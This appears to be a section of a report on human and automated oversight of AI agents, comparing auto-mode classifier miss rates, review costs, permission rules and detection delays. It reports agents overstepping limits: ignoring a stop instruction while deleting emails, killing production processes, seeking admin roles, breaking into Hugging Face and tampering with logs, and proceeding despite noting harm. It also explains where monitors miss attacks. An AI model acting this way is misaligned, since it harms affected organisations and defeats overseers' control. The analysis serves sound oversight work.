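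When the software blocks an action, it gives the agent a reason, and the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software returns decisions to a person. If the agent is running unattended, the session ends instead. Many blocked actions therefore never interrupt anybody, and a false alarm usually means only that the agent has to try again. Users can look through recent denials afterwards.

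The classifier's first stage, a quick filter, blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second stage reconsiders whatever the filter blocked, which reduced false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. If the purchasing agent had a detector with these rates, the second stage would spare reviewers about 810 false alarms a month but let through about one more harmful action, which would cost $20,000.

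The 0.4% comes from 10,000 real actions in Anthropic employees' sessions. The 17% comes from only 52 dangerous actions, so the true rate for actions of that kind could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. On 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, the classifier missed 5.7%.

Anthropic later gave the safety organisation Apollo Research two weeks to insert artificial attacks into records of real programming sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public, and reports that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Those figures include attacks that Apollo had shared with Anthropic before the changes, but the classifier also improved on a separate set that Anthropic never had. It caught about half of the attacks in that set that it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Anthropic warns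 that 7% is not the miss rate in ordinary use.

### Why the tests give such different miss rates

An independent test found far more misses. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. The requests made the user's goal clear but didn't specify the exact target, how far the action should reach or how much risk was acceptable. The tasks included cancelling jobs and restarting services, and the agent took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the unsafe ones. BestHub's summary of the study, *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, gives the count as 115 of 142.

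| Test of auto mode | Harmful actions in the test | Missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real sessions | 52 that somebody had noticed | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, artificial data leaks | 1,000 | 5.7% | not tested |
| Apollo Research, reported by Anthropic | Artificial attacks | 12%, then 7% after changes | not given |
| Ji and colleagues, all actions | 142 from ambiguous requests | 81.0% | 19.8% |
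| Ji and colleagues, only actions the classifier checked | 91 of those 142 | 70.3% | 31.9% |

Part of the gap comes from actions the classifier never checked. More than a third of the actions in Ji and colleagues' test were edits inside the project folder, which auto mode lets through. Judging by the published figures, these edits account for 51 of the 115 misses. In some tasks the agent could get the same result by editing a file as by running a command, so the exemption for edits mattered more than it would in ordinary programming.

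The classifier checked the other 64 missed actions and allowed them, probably because of the ambiguity. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in its test, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Ji and colleagues tested only cases where permission was unclear, so one would expect a much higher miss rate. They describe their requests as a different workload and don't think their result contradicts Anthropic's. Apollo's attacks differ from both because they were openly malicious, and a classifier can see that nobody asked for a data leak without having to interpret a vague request.

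How researchers find and label harmful actions also affects the rates. Anthropic took its 52 harmful actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or where somebody or something had flagged it afterwards. That set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may be harder to detect, so the true miss rate could be higher than 17%. In Ji and colleagues' test, according to BestHub, an AI model labelled each action safe or unsafe and people checked the labels. With ambiguous requests, reasonable people could disagree about many of those labels. The study dates from April 2026, four months before Anthropic reported its improvements. Wu and colleagues also tested auto mode, but with an OpenAI model as the classifier, so their result doesn't measure the system Anthropic's customers use.

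An organisation should therefore look for the test that most resembles its own work. If employees give the purchasing agent exact instructions, Anthropic's figures may be a fair guide to how well such a check performs. If they tell it to "sort out the supplier records", the test with ambiguous requests is a closer match.

The share of flags that turn out to be correct is a poor way to compare detectors across tests, because it depends on how common unsafe actions are. In Ji and colleagues' test, 27 of the 49 actions the classifier blocked (55%) were unsafe, even though it missed most of the harm. The purchasing company's detector, with 90% sensitivity and a 0.4% false alarm rate, reaches only 18% because just one in a thousand of the purchasing agent's actions is unsafe, compared with more than half in the test.

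### What a reviewer gains from flags

The argument for reviewing only flagged actions is that reviewers spend their limited time where harm is most likely. A reviewer who opened 209 of the purchasing agent's actions at random each month would see a harmful one about every five months. A reviewer who opens the first detector's 209 flags sees nine a month. If the software holds flagged actions for review and the reviewer stops 70% of the harmful ones, the company's loss falls from $200,000 a month to $74,000. The second detector gives the same result with eight hours of work, and its reviewer is more likely to stay alert.

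The reduction in human review can be much larger for programming agents. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar check that OpenAI built for Codex, its programming agent. Of an illustrative 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can work without asking. A second agent reviewed the other 720 and refused seven. The first agent found another way to continue in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720.

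Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands, which suggests that people who have to answer 720 requests may not read them carefully. With only three requests, they have time to consider each one.

### What silence can't prove

In the Codex example, no person reviewed the other 9,997 actions before they took effect. If the automatic reviewer wrongly approved one of the 713 actions it reviewed, or something harmful happened inside the sandbox, nobody was asked to review it. This is the central weakness of reviewing only what is flagged. A month without flags could mean that the agent did nothing wrong, that the detector missed what it did, or that the alerts went to an address nobody reads.

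The usual statistics don't show how many harmful actions a reviewer misses. Trębacz and colleagues monitor how often the Codex agent asks to leave the sandbox, how often the reviewer approves, how long the review takes and how often users overrule it. These figures measure how much the check gets in the way, but a harmful action that the reviewer approved would count as an ordinary approval. The team therefore looks for misses separately, with artificial cases and with people and AI systems that try to find weaknesses. It uses artificial cases because OpenAI's real traffic contains too few dangerous actions to test on. The reviewer caught 90.3% of the artificial cases in which an agent went beyond its instructions.

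A steady number of blocks doesn't prove that a detector works either. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and calls this evidence that auto mode is effective. But if the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, about 10% of sessions with 26 actions each would include a block even if every action were harmless. Someone has to review the blocked actions to find out whether any were dangerous.

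### Sampling the actions nobody flagged

A person can remedy this by checking a small random sample of the actions that nothing flagged. Suppose Oduya checks 200 of these a month, which takes him just under seven hours at two minutes each. He has only a 2% chance of finding the one harmful action that the first detector misses each month among about 9,800 unflagged ones. The sample is far more useful when the detector misses a whole type of harm. If the agent also paid 100 inflated prices a month and no rule or detector covered prices, he would have an 87% chance of opening at least one of them, and could then search the log for the rest.

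Oduya can also use the sample to test the supplier's claim that the detector has 90% sensitivity. Suppose that in three months the detector flags 27 harmful actions, and he finds two more in a random 600 of the 29,400 unflagged ones. The best estimate is that the detector missed 98, so its sensitivity is about 22%. With only two finds, that estimate is very uncertain, and the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 350. But even 12 would put the sensitivity at 69%, well below the claim. If he found none, the detector could still have missed up to about 150, so a sample of this size can't confirm the supplier's claim, though it can show that the claim is false.

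The software has to draw the sample from every unflagged action, including types that the detector never checks. A sample drawn only from auto mode's decisions, for example, would leave out the file edits that caused many of the misses in Ji and colleagues' test. Mixing the sampled actions into the reviewer's queue without marking which ones the detector flagged also helps, because Oduya might only glance at an order if he knew the detector had passed it.

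## Choosing which actions get which review

The purchasing agent does many kinds of work, and the company can review each kind differently. People who use agents already combine methods of oversight. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, who set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the result. To choose its mix deliberately, the company has to ask what would happen if the agent got each type of action wrong.

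### Six questions about each type of action

The first question is whether anyone can undo the action, and for how long, because the answer may rule out reviewing it afterwards. A Friday review, for example, is too late for a change to bank details that takes effect in Thursday's payment run. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a request for permission made after an irreversible action as "notification rather than control". It's worth finding out whether IT can add an undo window, because that may make later review possible.

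The next question is how bad the worst case could be. Anthropic graded the harm in Claude Code sessions on a scale from 0 to 10, where overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. A company can write a similar scale for its own work. The grade should reflect the worst plausible outcome. Most changes of bank details are honest, for example, but a forged one can redirect every later payment. Limiting what an agent can do makes the worst case less severe. If it can't place an order above $5,000, one bad order can't cost much more than that.

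A company should ask separately how many people or records an action affects, because a small mistake repeated 40,000 times can do a lot of harm. Anthropic describes an agent on its own systems that tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods, which are units of running software. It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. The automated check stopped it. A company should look at an agent's total actions over a day as well as each action, because otherwise the agent could send 5,000 separate emails without reaching the limit on mass mailings.

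Delaying a stationery order does very little harm, but an infected computer can spread the infection while the agent waits for permission to disconnect it. If waiting is dangerous and the action is easy to reverse, the agent should act at once and alert someone.

It is harder to determine whether a reviewer can tell good actions from bad ones with the facts available, because reviewers are poor judges of this. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a programming agent. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found far more defects on some than on others.

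The kind of harm also matters. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* analyses about 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands. Players missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands and 35.0% of those that would access things outside the task, such as stored passwords. They approved one harmful command 64.7% of the time because it had a routine name, even though the log above it showed what it would do. The players were volunteers under time pressure and about a third of the commands were threats, so the differences between kinds of command are more informative than the rates themselves, which won't match those in an office.

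If a reviewer can't tell whether an action should be approved, adding an approval step changes little. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that when approvals are a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the policy states.

Finally, the company should ask whether a detector can recognise the harm. Fixed rules can flag every change of bank details but can't recognise an unwise order. If neither a person nor a detector can recognise the harm, the company has to limit the damage the agent can do or ban the action.

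### A table for typical business actions

The table applies these questions to an ordinary company. Its assignments are suggestions, and a company with different undo windows or limits should change them.

| Action | What decides it | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Order stationery, up to $5,000 | The company can cancel until the order ships; small loss | Runs at once; weekly random sample |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Hard to undo after the payment run; large loss; a phone call settles it | Pre-approval, every time |
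| Change a supplier's phone number | Easy to undo, but it can defeat the phone check on a later bank change | Pre-approval |
| Add a matched invoice under $10,000 to the payment run | Known account; an order and a delivery to compare it with | Runs by rule; random sample |
| Add a larger invoice, or the first for a new account | Large loss; a rule can find every case | Flag and hold, plus a week's delay for new accounts |
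| Answer one customer's question about an order | Nobody can recall it, but the harm is usually small | Runs at once; detector for personal data; sample |
| Email all customers | Nobody can recall it; thousands of people | Pre-approval of the text and the recipient list |
| Delete old files | Depends on whether a copy remains | Runs with a 30-day undo window; pre-approval for permanent deletion |
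| Disconnect an infected computer | Delay is dangerous; easy to reverse | Runs at once; immediate alert |
| Reject a job applicant | Serious for the applicant, who may never learn of a mistake | A person decides, with the full application |
| Release the payment run, give itself permissions or edit its own log | Severe worst case; the agent doesn't need to do it | Ban |

Many companies seem to make similar distinctions. G2's *Bounded Autonomy*, a survey report that advises software vendors on what buyers want, found that 77% of organisations require human approval in sensitive work. Another 17% allow AI no autonomy in regulated or high-stakes work.

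*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, which sorts actions by reversibility and impact, warns that categories that are too broad block safe actions, while those that are too narrow need constant maintenance. Eleven rows are manageable, but the agent will sooner or later try something that isn't on the list. Such actions should go to a person by default.

Software has to enforce the table, because an instruction to an agent doesn't remove its ability to act. A safety researcher once told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her inbox and carried on when she told it to stop.

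### Comparing the expected costs

The questions show which reviews are possible, and a rough calculation shows which are worth paying for. The monthly cost of an arrangement is the cost of review and delay plus the harm that gets through:

cost = 2*R* + 1*W* + *L*(*H* − *K* × *c* × *u*).

The quantities, again invented for the purchasing agent, are:

- *R* is the number of actions a person reviews, at $2 each, which pays for about three minutes of an employee who costs $40 an hour.
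- *W* is the number of actions that wait for a decision, at $1 each.
- *H* is the number of harmful actions, 10 out of 10,000, and *L* is the loss from each, $20,000.
- *K* is the number of harmful actions that reach a reviewer, and *c* is the reviewer's catch rate.
- *u* is the share of the loss that a catch prevents. It is 1 if the action hasn't happened yet and, in this example, 0.5 if it has.

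| Arrangement | Reviews | Harmful actions caught | Review and delay | Remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | $0 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Approve everything, 50% catch rate | 10,000 | 5 | $30,000 | $100,000 | $130,000 |
| Approve everything, 13.6% catch rate | 10,000 | 1.4 | $30,000 | $172,800 | $202,800 |
| Review a random 5% afterwards, 80% catch rate | 500 | 0.4 | $1,000 | $196,000 | $197,000 |
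| Flag and hold, 70% catch rate | 209 | 6.3 | $626 | $74,000 | about $74,600 |
| Same flags, but as alerts afterwards | 209 | 6.3 | $418 | $137,000 | about $137,400 |

The last two rows use the detector from the previous section that flags 90% of harmful actions and 2% of harmless ones.

Approving everything costs $30,000 a month and saves $2,000 for each percentage point of harmful actions that reviewers catch, so it pays only if they catch more than 15%. If they caught 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, the company would be $2,800 a month worse off than with no review. If they caught 50%, approving everything would be much cheaper than no review, but still far more expensive than flag and hold.

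The ranking depends on the inputs. In the table below, each row changes one input and leaves the others as they were.

| Input | What changes |
|---|---|
| Catch rate when approving everything | Above about 78%, approving everything is cheaper than flag and hold |
| Detector sensitivity | Below about 50%, flag and hold costs more than approving everything at a 50% catch rate |
| Cost of each delay | Above about $300, alerts are cheaper than flag and hold |
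| Loss per harmful action | Below $6,000, approving everything at a 50% catch rate costs more than no review |
| Number of harmful actions | Below three a month, the same is true |

Detector sensitivity is the most worrying input, because suppliers' figures may come from easier cases. Flag and hold would cost about $179,300 a month at the rates Ji and colleagues measured for auto mode with ambiguous requests.

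The price of a review hardly affects the total cost of flag and hold. If each check took ten minutes and cost $6.67, flag and hold would cost only about $1,000 more, while approving everything would cost nearly $47,000 more. But the company also needs enough staff, and Oduya doesn't have time for ten-minute checks on all 209 flags. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When the queue exceeds that load, the company has to slow the agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

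### Doing the sum for each type of action

Expected harm varies widely across the 10,000 actions, which an average doesn't show. Suppose, as before, that 200 of the month's actions change supplier records and that these include seven of the ten harmful ones. The expected harm from one record change is then $700, compared with about $6 for any other action. If review before approval costs $3 per action, including delay, it is worthwhile for record changes if the reviewer catches more than 0.4% of the harmful ones. For the other actions, the reviewer would have to catch about 49%.

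So the company could hold all 200 record changes for approval and use the detector to choose which other actions to hold. With a 70% catch rate throughout, this costs about $65,400 a month, $9,200 less than relying on the detector alone. The saving comes from catching harmful record changes that the detector would have missed.

*The Stochastic Gap* (2026) gives a general formula for this approach. The formula includes how often an agent is expected to reach each kind of decision, an extra cost for each decision sent to a person, and a penalty for errors. Letting the agent decide more by itself reduces the cost of review but increases exposure to its mistakes.

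The calculation so far also treats each mistake separately, but an agent may build on its earlier mistakes. If it records the wrong price for an item, every later order may use that price. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes this effect in a simple model. If *a* is the share of actions that nobody reviews, *c* here is the cost of a review, *h* is the expected harm from an unreviewed action and *β* measures how strongly mistakes spread, the cost per action is

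(1 − *a*)*c* + *ah*(1 + *βa*).

When mistakes don't spread (*β* = 0), the cheapest choice is to review everything if *h* is greater than *c* and nothing if *h* is smaller. When mistakes do spread and *h* is smaller than *c*, it can be cheapest to review only some actions. The best unreviewed share is then (*c* − *h*)/(2*βh*), if this is between 0 and 1. In the book's example, the expected harm is a third of the cost of a review and the best unreviewed share is 78%, so a person reviews about a fifth of the actions.

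The model is conceptual and assumes that every review works. The purchasing agent's expected harm averages $20 per action, and a review costs $3 including the delay. Under the model, the company should therefore review every action. But if reviewers catch 13.6% of harmful actions, a review would prevent about $2.72 of harm on average, so reviewing everything would lose the company money.

### What the sum leaves out

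Reviewers also refuse good actions, and somebody has to sort out these mistakes. If reviewers refused good actions as often as the volunteers Hossain and colleagues tested with a conventional prompt, and each wrong refusal cost $20, requiring approval for every action would cost another $16,600 a month, and flag and hold would cost about another $330. In the scalex.dev game, players blocked a common command for clearing out old build files 45% of the time. Some agent tools let the reviewer edit an action's details before approving it, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, so reviewers could correct some partly wrong actions instead of refusing them.

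The calculation also leaves out what people learn from reviews. Reviewing a random 5% of actions afterwards reveals new types of mistake and, in the first few months, provides the numbers this calculation needs, such as how many actions are harmful. A manager who considers only the $3,000 a month it saves might cut it.

A monthly average can make a rare catastrophe look minor. A loss of $6 million once in ten years averages $50,000 a month, which is less than the ordinary fraud costs in this example. A company that couldn't survive losing $6 million at once should prevent that loss even if prevention costs more than $50,000 a month.

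Some of the harm also falls on people outside the company. A rejected job applicant loses a chance of work, and a small supplier whose payment went to a thief may be unable to pay its staff. Neither loss appears in the company's accounts unless somebody sues. Where the law or ordinary fairness requires a person to decide, the company can't leave the decision to an AI to save the cost of review.

### When people write the rules themselves

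A table like the one above is a set of *standing rules*, which set out in advance what an agent may do. A company could let each employee write the rules for their own agent instead of having specialists write them. Ting Yan tested a version of this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, with 113 people in the United States who had no professional software background.

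The participants supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, an airport trip and tidying up afterwards. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were part of the assigned task. The other seven, which Yan calls *overreach*, went beyond it and included adding $12 travel insurance, reading bank transactions and posting publicly that the user was travelling.

One group approved or refused every action. Another had an automated reviewer, which allowed eight harmless actions and sent ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions. The remaining group wrote four standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

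| | Approving every action | Automated reviewer | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the software asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjusting for differences between the actions and the order in which they appeared, Yan found that standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). Standing rules also blocked 14.5 points less than the automated reviewer, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

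The rules were weak mainly because most of them left the decision to the participants. Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". Under the "ask" rules, they reviewed 199 overreach actions during the day and approved 133. Only 15 overreach actions ran automatically. Even for private information, where "never" would have blocked all the overreach without blocking anything useful, 23 of 35 people chose "ask".

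It is less clear why people with standing rules approved so much more when asked. Those who had chosen "never" didn't see the requests their rule blocked, so the 66.8% leaves out some of the most cautious decisions. This can't explain the weaker protection overall, though, because the 39.6% counts everything "never" rules blocked. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the study can't show this. People in all three groups felt similarly in control.

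Yan assigned participants at random at first, but later put all new recruits in the standing-rules group to bring up its numbers. These later recruits don't seem to have caused the result, because the gap between standing rules and approving everything was 25.0 points among people recruited before the change. That estimate is rougher, since only 16 of those people had standing rules.

### How far this applies to trained staff

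The percentages probably don't carry over to a reviewer like Oduya. The participants had about 11 minutes, no real money at stake and no procedure to follow. They were also judging errands done for them, and some may have welcomed the extra help. Most people in every group approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, which was overreach but hardly harmful. Oduya, by contrast, checks bank changes against a phone number, and his company's rules came from the agent's owner.

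Even trained reviewers can approve too readily. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that developers who review code written by AI agents approved more of it as they gained exposure. Among developers who reviewed several agents' work, approval rates rose by 9.4 percentage points for Codex, 9.8 for GitHub Copilot and 8.7 for Devin. The similar increases suggest that the reviewers changed, but all three agents may also have improved over the same period, and the study had too little data to separate these explanations.

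The lesson about "ask" is more likely to apply at work, because it follows from what the rule does. A company whose policy sends most actions to a person has put off those decisions, and a manager can count the "ask" entries to see how many. Yan suggests narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one known recipient while still asking about new ones. For reversible actions, the software could run a short countdown and go ahead unless the user cancels.

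Rules depend on the software recognising which actions they cover. Yan built a classifier that sorts an agent's tools into categories. In a simulation of rules that ban certain categories outright, the classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools in those categories. Sending uncertain cases to a person reduced this to 11%.

Claude Code's auto mode ignores "allow" rules so broad that they would let the agent run any program. Its automated check is also designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the organisation. A user who wants to take such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

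### Approving, intervening or removing the permission

Some people want a person to decide before every consequential act because some harm is permanent. Singapore's IMDA takes this view of payments and permanent deletions. People who hold this view see low catch rates as a reason to improve the approval step. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* says organisations should measure whether overseers detect problems and how well they intervene, because having an "approve" button doesn't show that oversight works. This position is convincing for the ten bank changes a week that Oduya checks by phone, but much weaker for 10,000 actions a month, where the purchasing company needs a catch rate that Anthropic's testers didn't reach.

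Mitchell and colleagues doubt that streams of approval requests can work, because "oversight degrades the overseer". They draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to take over. Mitchell and colleagues would rather have people follow the work closely enough to step in, and they propose displays that help overseers keep track of what the agent is doing, deliberate pauses at important moments, training in recognising fatigue, and rotation of the people on duty.

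Reid and colleagues add that overseers need the power to pause a workflow, withdraw the agent's access and undo its actions. They also suggest reserving some decisions for people so that they keep their skills. But Bainbridge's point also applies to people who watch, because someone who intervenes twice a month gets even less practice than someone who approves requests all day.

Others would restrict permissions before relying on any reviewer. The scalex.dev analysis argues that developers often can't know what has changed behind a familiar command, so agents should get broad permissions only once there are better safeguards, such as isolated environments. The programmer Simon Willison notes that even the automated checks in auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. Withholding a permission blocks every attempt and doesn't depend on a reviewer staying alert. For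 example, Anthropic's check stopped an agent that had been asked for read-only access to billing and tried to grant a role with full administrative control. If the agent's account had been unable to grant that role, the attempt would have failed without the check.

But restrictions have drawbacks. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", because somebody has to configure each new capability. Reid and colleagues observe that organisations often get risk assessors to approve an agent by limiting what it can do, which leaves it suited mainly to procedural tasks.

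Much of this disagreement is about how well reviewers perform and how much useful work a restriction prevents, and both vary by action. Oduya already spends 100 minutes a week checking bank changes. Typing in the ten account numbers himself would take perhaps ten more minutes, and the agent would no longer need access to that field. This is worth doing, provided someone else checks what he types. Taking away the agent's permission to place orders would be a mistake, because the company bought it to do that. For orders, the company has to accept some mistakes, keep the spending limit low and review what it can.

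## How weak oversight delays the discovery of security problems

A company that doesn't check its AI purchasing agent's work may keep paying a thief until the real supplier complains. Infosecurity Magazine reported that many security professionals in an ISACA poll published in March 2026 believed their organisation would struggle to identify an AI security problem because people don't oversee the systems enough.

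ISACA's release doesn't show whether weak oversight delays the discovery of security problems. It gives the share of respondents reporting each kind of oversight, and how confident respondents were that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to its leaders or to regulators. 43% had high confidence and 27% had little or none. An investigation starts only once somebody knows about the incident, so these answers don't measure how well organisations notice problems. ISACA also didn't report whether respondents with weaker oversight were less confident.

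The published totals are not enough to make that comparison. Anywhere from none to all of the 20% who didn't know how people oversee AI could be among the 27% with little or no confidence. Even a large overlap might only mean that some respondents know little about their organisation's AI. Weak oversight may well be linked to late discovery, but the evidence for that has to come from other sources.

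### The steps from a harmful action to its discovery

Suppose the purchasing agent has replaced a supplier's account number with a thief's. For the company to learn of this through its own oversight, five things have to happen:

1. The change leaves a record that the agent can't alter.
2. Somebody can trace the record to the agent. If the agent and three clerks share a login, the log shows that the number changed but not who changed it.
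3. The change looks different from permitted work. A thief's account number looks like any other, so a reviewer needs the email behind it or an answer from the supplier.
4. The record reaches a person who looks at it.
5. That person reports it to somebody who can act, by correcting the record, calling the bank or stopping the agent.

The company discovers the change only if every step works, so the chance of discovery is the product of each step's chance of working once the earlier steps have worked. If each of these chances is 90%, the company discovers 59% of harmful actions (0.9^5). If one step's chance is only 20%, the company discovers 13%. Perfecting one of the other four steps would raise this to only about 15%, while improving the weak step to 40% would double it. A company with good logs that nobody reads therefore gains little from better logs.

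Agents sometimes interfere with the records of their own actions. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' actions and found that they had run a large project to tamper with the logs (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

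In other cases the record contains a clear warning. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate software through its screens, on tasks where following the request would cause harm. In 50% to 87% of the harmful runs, depending on the model and its settings, the agent wrote down the conflict and went ahead anyway. One noted that a booking was for an MRI scan, which is dangerous for a patient with a pacemaker, and anyone who read that line would have seen the problem. To set an alert for such remarks, a company would also need to know how often agents write them during harmless work.

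### Where each kind of review breaks the chain

| Arrangement | Where the chain tends to break |
|---|---|
| Pre-approval | The approver takes the change for permitted work, or refuses it and tells nobody |
| Post-hoc review | Most records never reach a reviewer, and the rest reach one days later |
| Flagged-activity review | A harmful change that looks normal raises no flag, so nobody looks at it |
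| Unknown oversight role | Perhaps nobody looks, and a person who notices something by chance doesn't know whom to tell |

Pre-approval puts every action before a person, but only if people leave it switched on. Problems with user review were a factor in 105 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, and automatic approval was involved in 80 of those 105. Review therefore usually failed because nobody saw the request, rather than because somebody saw it and couldn't judge it.

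An attack can also go undiscovered when the reviewer refuses the request. If Martin Oduya refuses a forged change of bank details and goes on to the next request, he has saved the company one payment, but nobody else knows that a thief is writing to the agent. The thief can try again next week, when Elena Kraus is covering for Oduya. The company learns of the attack only if refusals for suspected fraud go to somebody who investigates them.

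When nobody knows who oversees an agent, the company may not discover a security problem even if the log is complete, the agent has a separate account and anyone would recognise the forged email. The log may go unread, and a clerk's warning can be forwarded from one inbox to another until after the payment run. Naming an owner and a reviewer fixes both problems and costs far less than new monitoring software.

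### How many harmful actions come before the first discovery

*Detection delay* is the time between a harmful action and the moment the organisation learns of it. When an agent has a continuing fault, or a thief keeps sending it forged emails, the company gets a new chance to notice with every harmful action. Call the chance of noticing each one *q*, and suppose for now that it is the same every time and doesn't depend on what happened before. The chance that the company first notices the *n*th harmful action is

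(1 − *q*)^(*n* − 1) × *q*,

and the average value of *n* is 1/*q*. If the company notices one in four, for example, it will on average need four harmful actions to discover the problem.

The purchasing agent takes ten harmful actions a month, or one every three days. The delay in the table, in days from when the fault begins, is therefore three times the number of harmful actions. This assumes that anyone who notices a harmful action reports it at once.

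| Arrangement | Chance of noticing each | Average number up to the first discovery | Average delay | Nine times in ten, discovery within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything, 13.6% catch rate | 13.6% | 7.4 | 22 days | 48 days |
| Review a random 5%, 80% catch rate | 4% | 25 | 75 days | 171 days |
| Review flags, 90% detector sensitivity, 70% catch rate | 63% | 1.6 | 5 days | 9 days |

If each harmful action costs $20,000, a company that requires approval for every action loses about $127,000 before a reviewer stops a harmful one. If it reviews a random sample instead, it loses about $500,000, less whatever it can recover from the last harmful action. If the software holds flagged actions, the average loss before the first discovery is about $12,000. Reviewing the sample weekly can delay discovery by up to seven more days, because sampled actions wait until Friday.

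The delay when someone approves every action depends heavily on the catch rate, and 13.6% is low. In a study by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers refused 45% of unsafe actions with a conventional prompt and 76% with the fullest request. Those rates would shorten the delay to about seven and four days respectively, which is as good as the detector. But half of the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe, so they had far more reason to be suspicious than someone who sees one harmful action in a thousand.

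Discovery takes longer when warnings don't reach somebody who can act. If only one in four does, the chance of discovery per action falls to a quarter of what it was. The average delay rises from 22 to 88 days when people approve everything, and from 5 to 19 days with the detector. A company is in roughly this position if it has good reviewers but its staff don't know who is responsible for oversight.

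### Why the real delay is probably longer

The calculation counts each harmful action as an independent chance to notice the problem, but the reasons for missing one usually apply to the next. If a forged email fools Oduya on Monday, a similar one will probably fool him on Thursday.

Suppose the agent has one of two faults, each equally likely. Reviewers notice 25.2% of harmful actions from the more obvious fault and 2% of those from the other. The average catch rate is still 13.6%, but the average number of harmful actions before discovery is about 4 for the obvious fault and 50 for the other, or 27 overall. The average delay is therefore 81 days instead of 22. Whenever the chance of noticing varies between faults, the average delay is longer than a calculation from the average catch rate would give.

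A detector can make the difference more extreme. A sensitivity of 90% might mean that it flags nine in ten harmful actions of every kind, or that it flags nine kinds every time and never flags the tenth. In the second case, a company whose fault causes one of the nine kinds discovers it in about four days, but a company whose fault causes the tenth doesn't discover it until a supplier complains, an auditor finds the loss or a random check includes one of the harmful actions.

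Reviewers have only one opportunity to catch a harmful action that happens once. If the agent leaks a customer list once, reviewing a 5% sample of its actions with an 80% catch rate gives a 4% chance of finding the leak, and that chance does not increase over time.

### How long discovery took in 2026

Several AI developers have published or confirmed the dates of incidents in which their own agents got into other organisations' systems. The table gives the date of each step in the discovery of these incidents. In every case except the Australian one, the agents were taking part in hacking tests, often without the safeguards that the developers build into their public products. The incidents therefore don't indicate how often an ordinary company's agent does such things.

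| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public learned | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent in a Medicare statistics portal in Australia | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | By 12 August | Late September, from the Australian government | OpenAI, searching old records |
| OpenAI agents in Hugging Face's systems | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | Hugging Face |
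| Anthropic's models in three organisations' systems | From April | 24 July | 30 July | Anthropic, searching old records |
| Anthropic's model in a fourth case | January | August | 9 September | Anthropic, after finding records its first search had missed |
| Google's model in three companies' systems | May | By late July | 18 September | Irregular, the testing firm, told the developers |

The Medicare dates come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November. The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's technical report. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) is Anthropic's own account, and Mint's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* covers the later case. The Google dates come from Sabin's *Google is the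 latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026).

OpenAI knew about the Hugging Face breach seven to nine days after it happened. Discovery took up to about eight weeks in the Medicare case, up to three months in the Google case, 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents, and six to eight months for its fourth.

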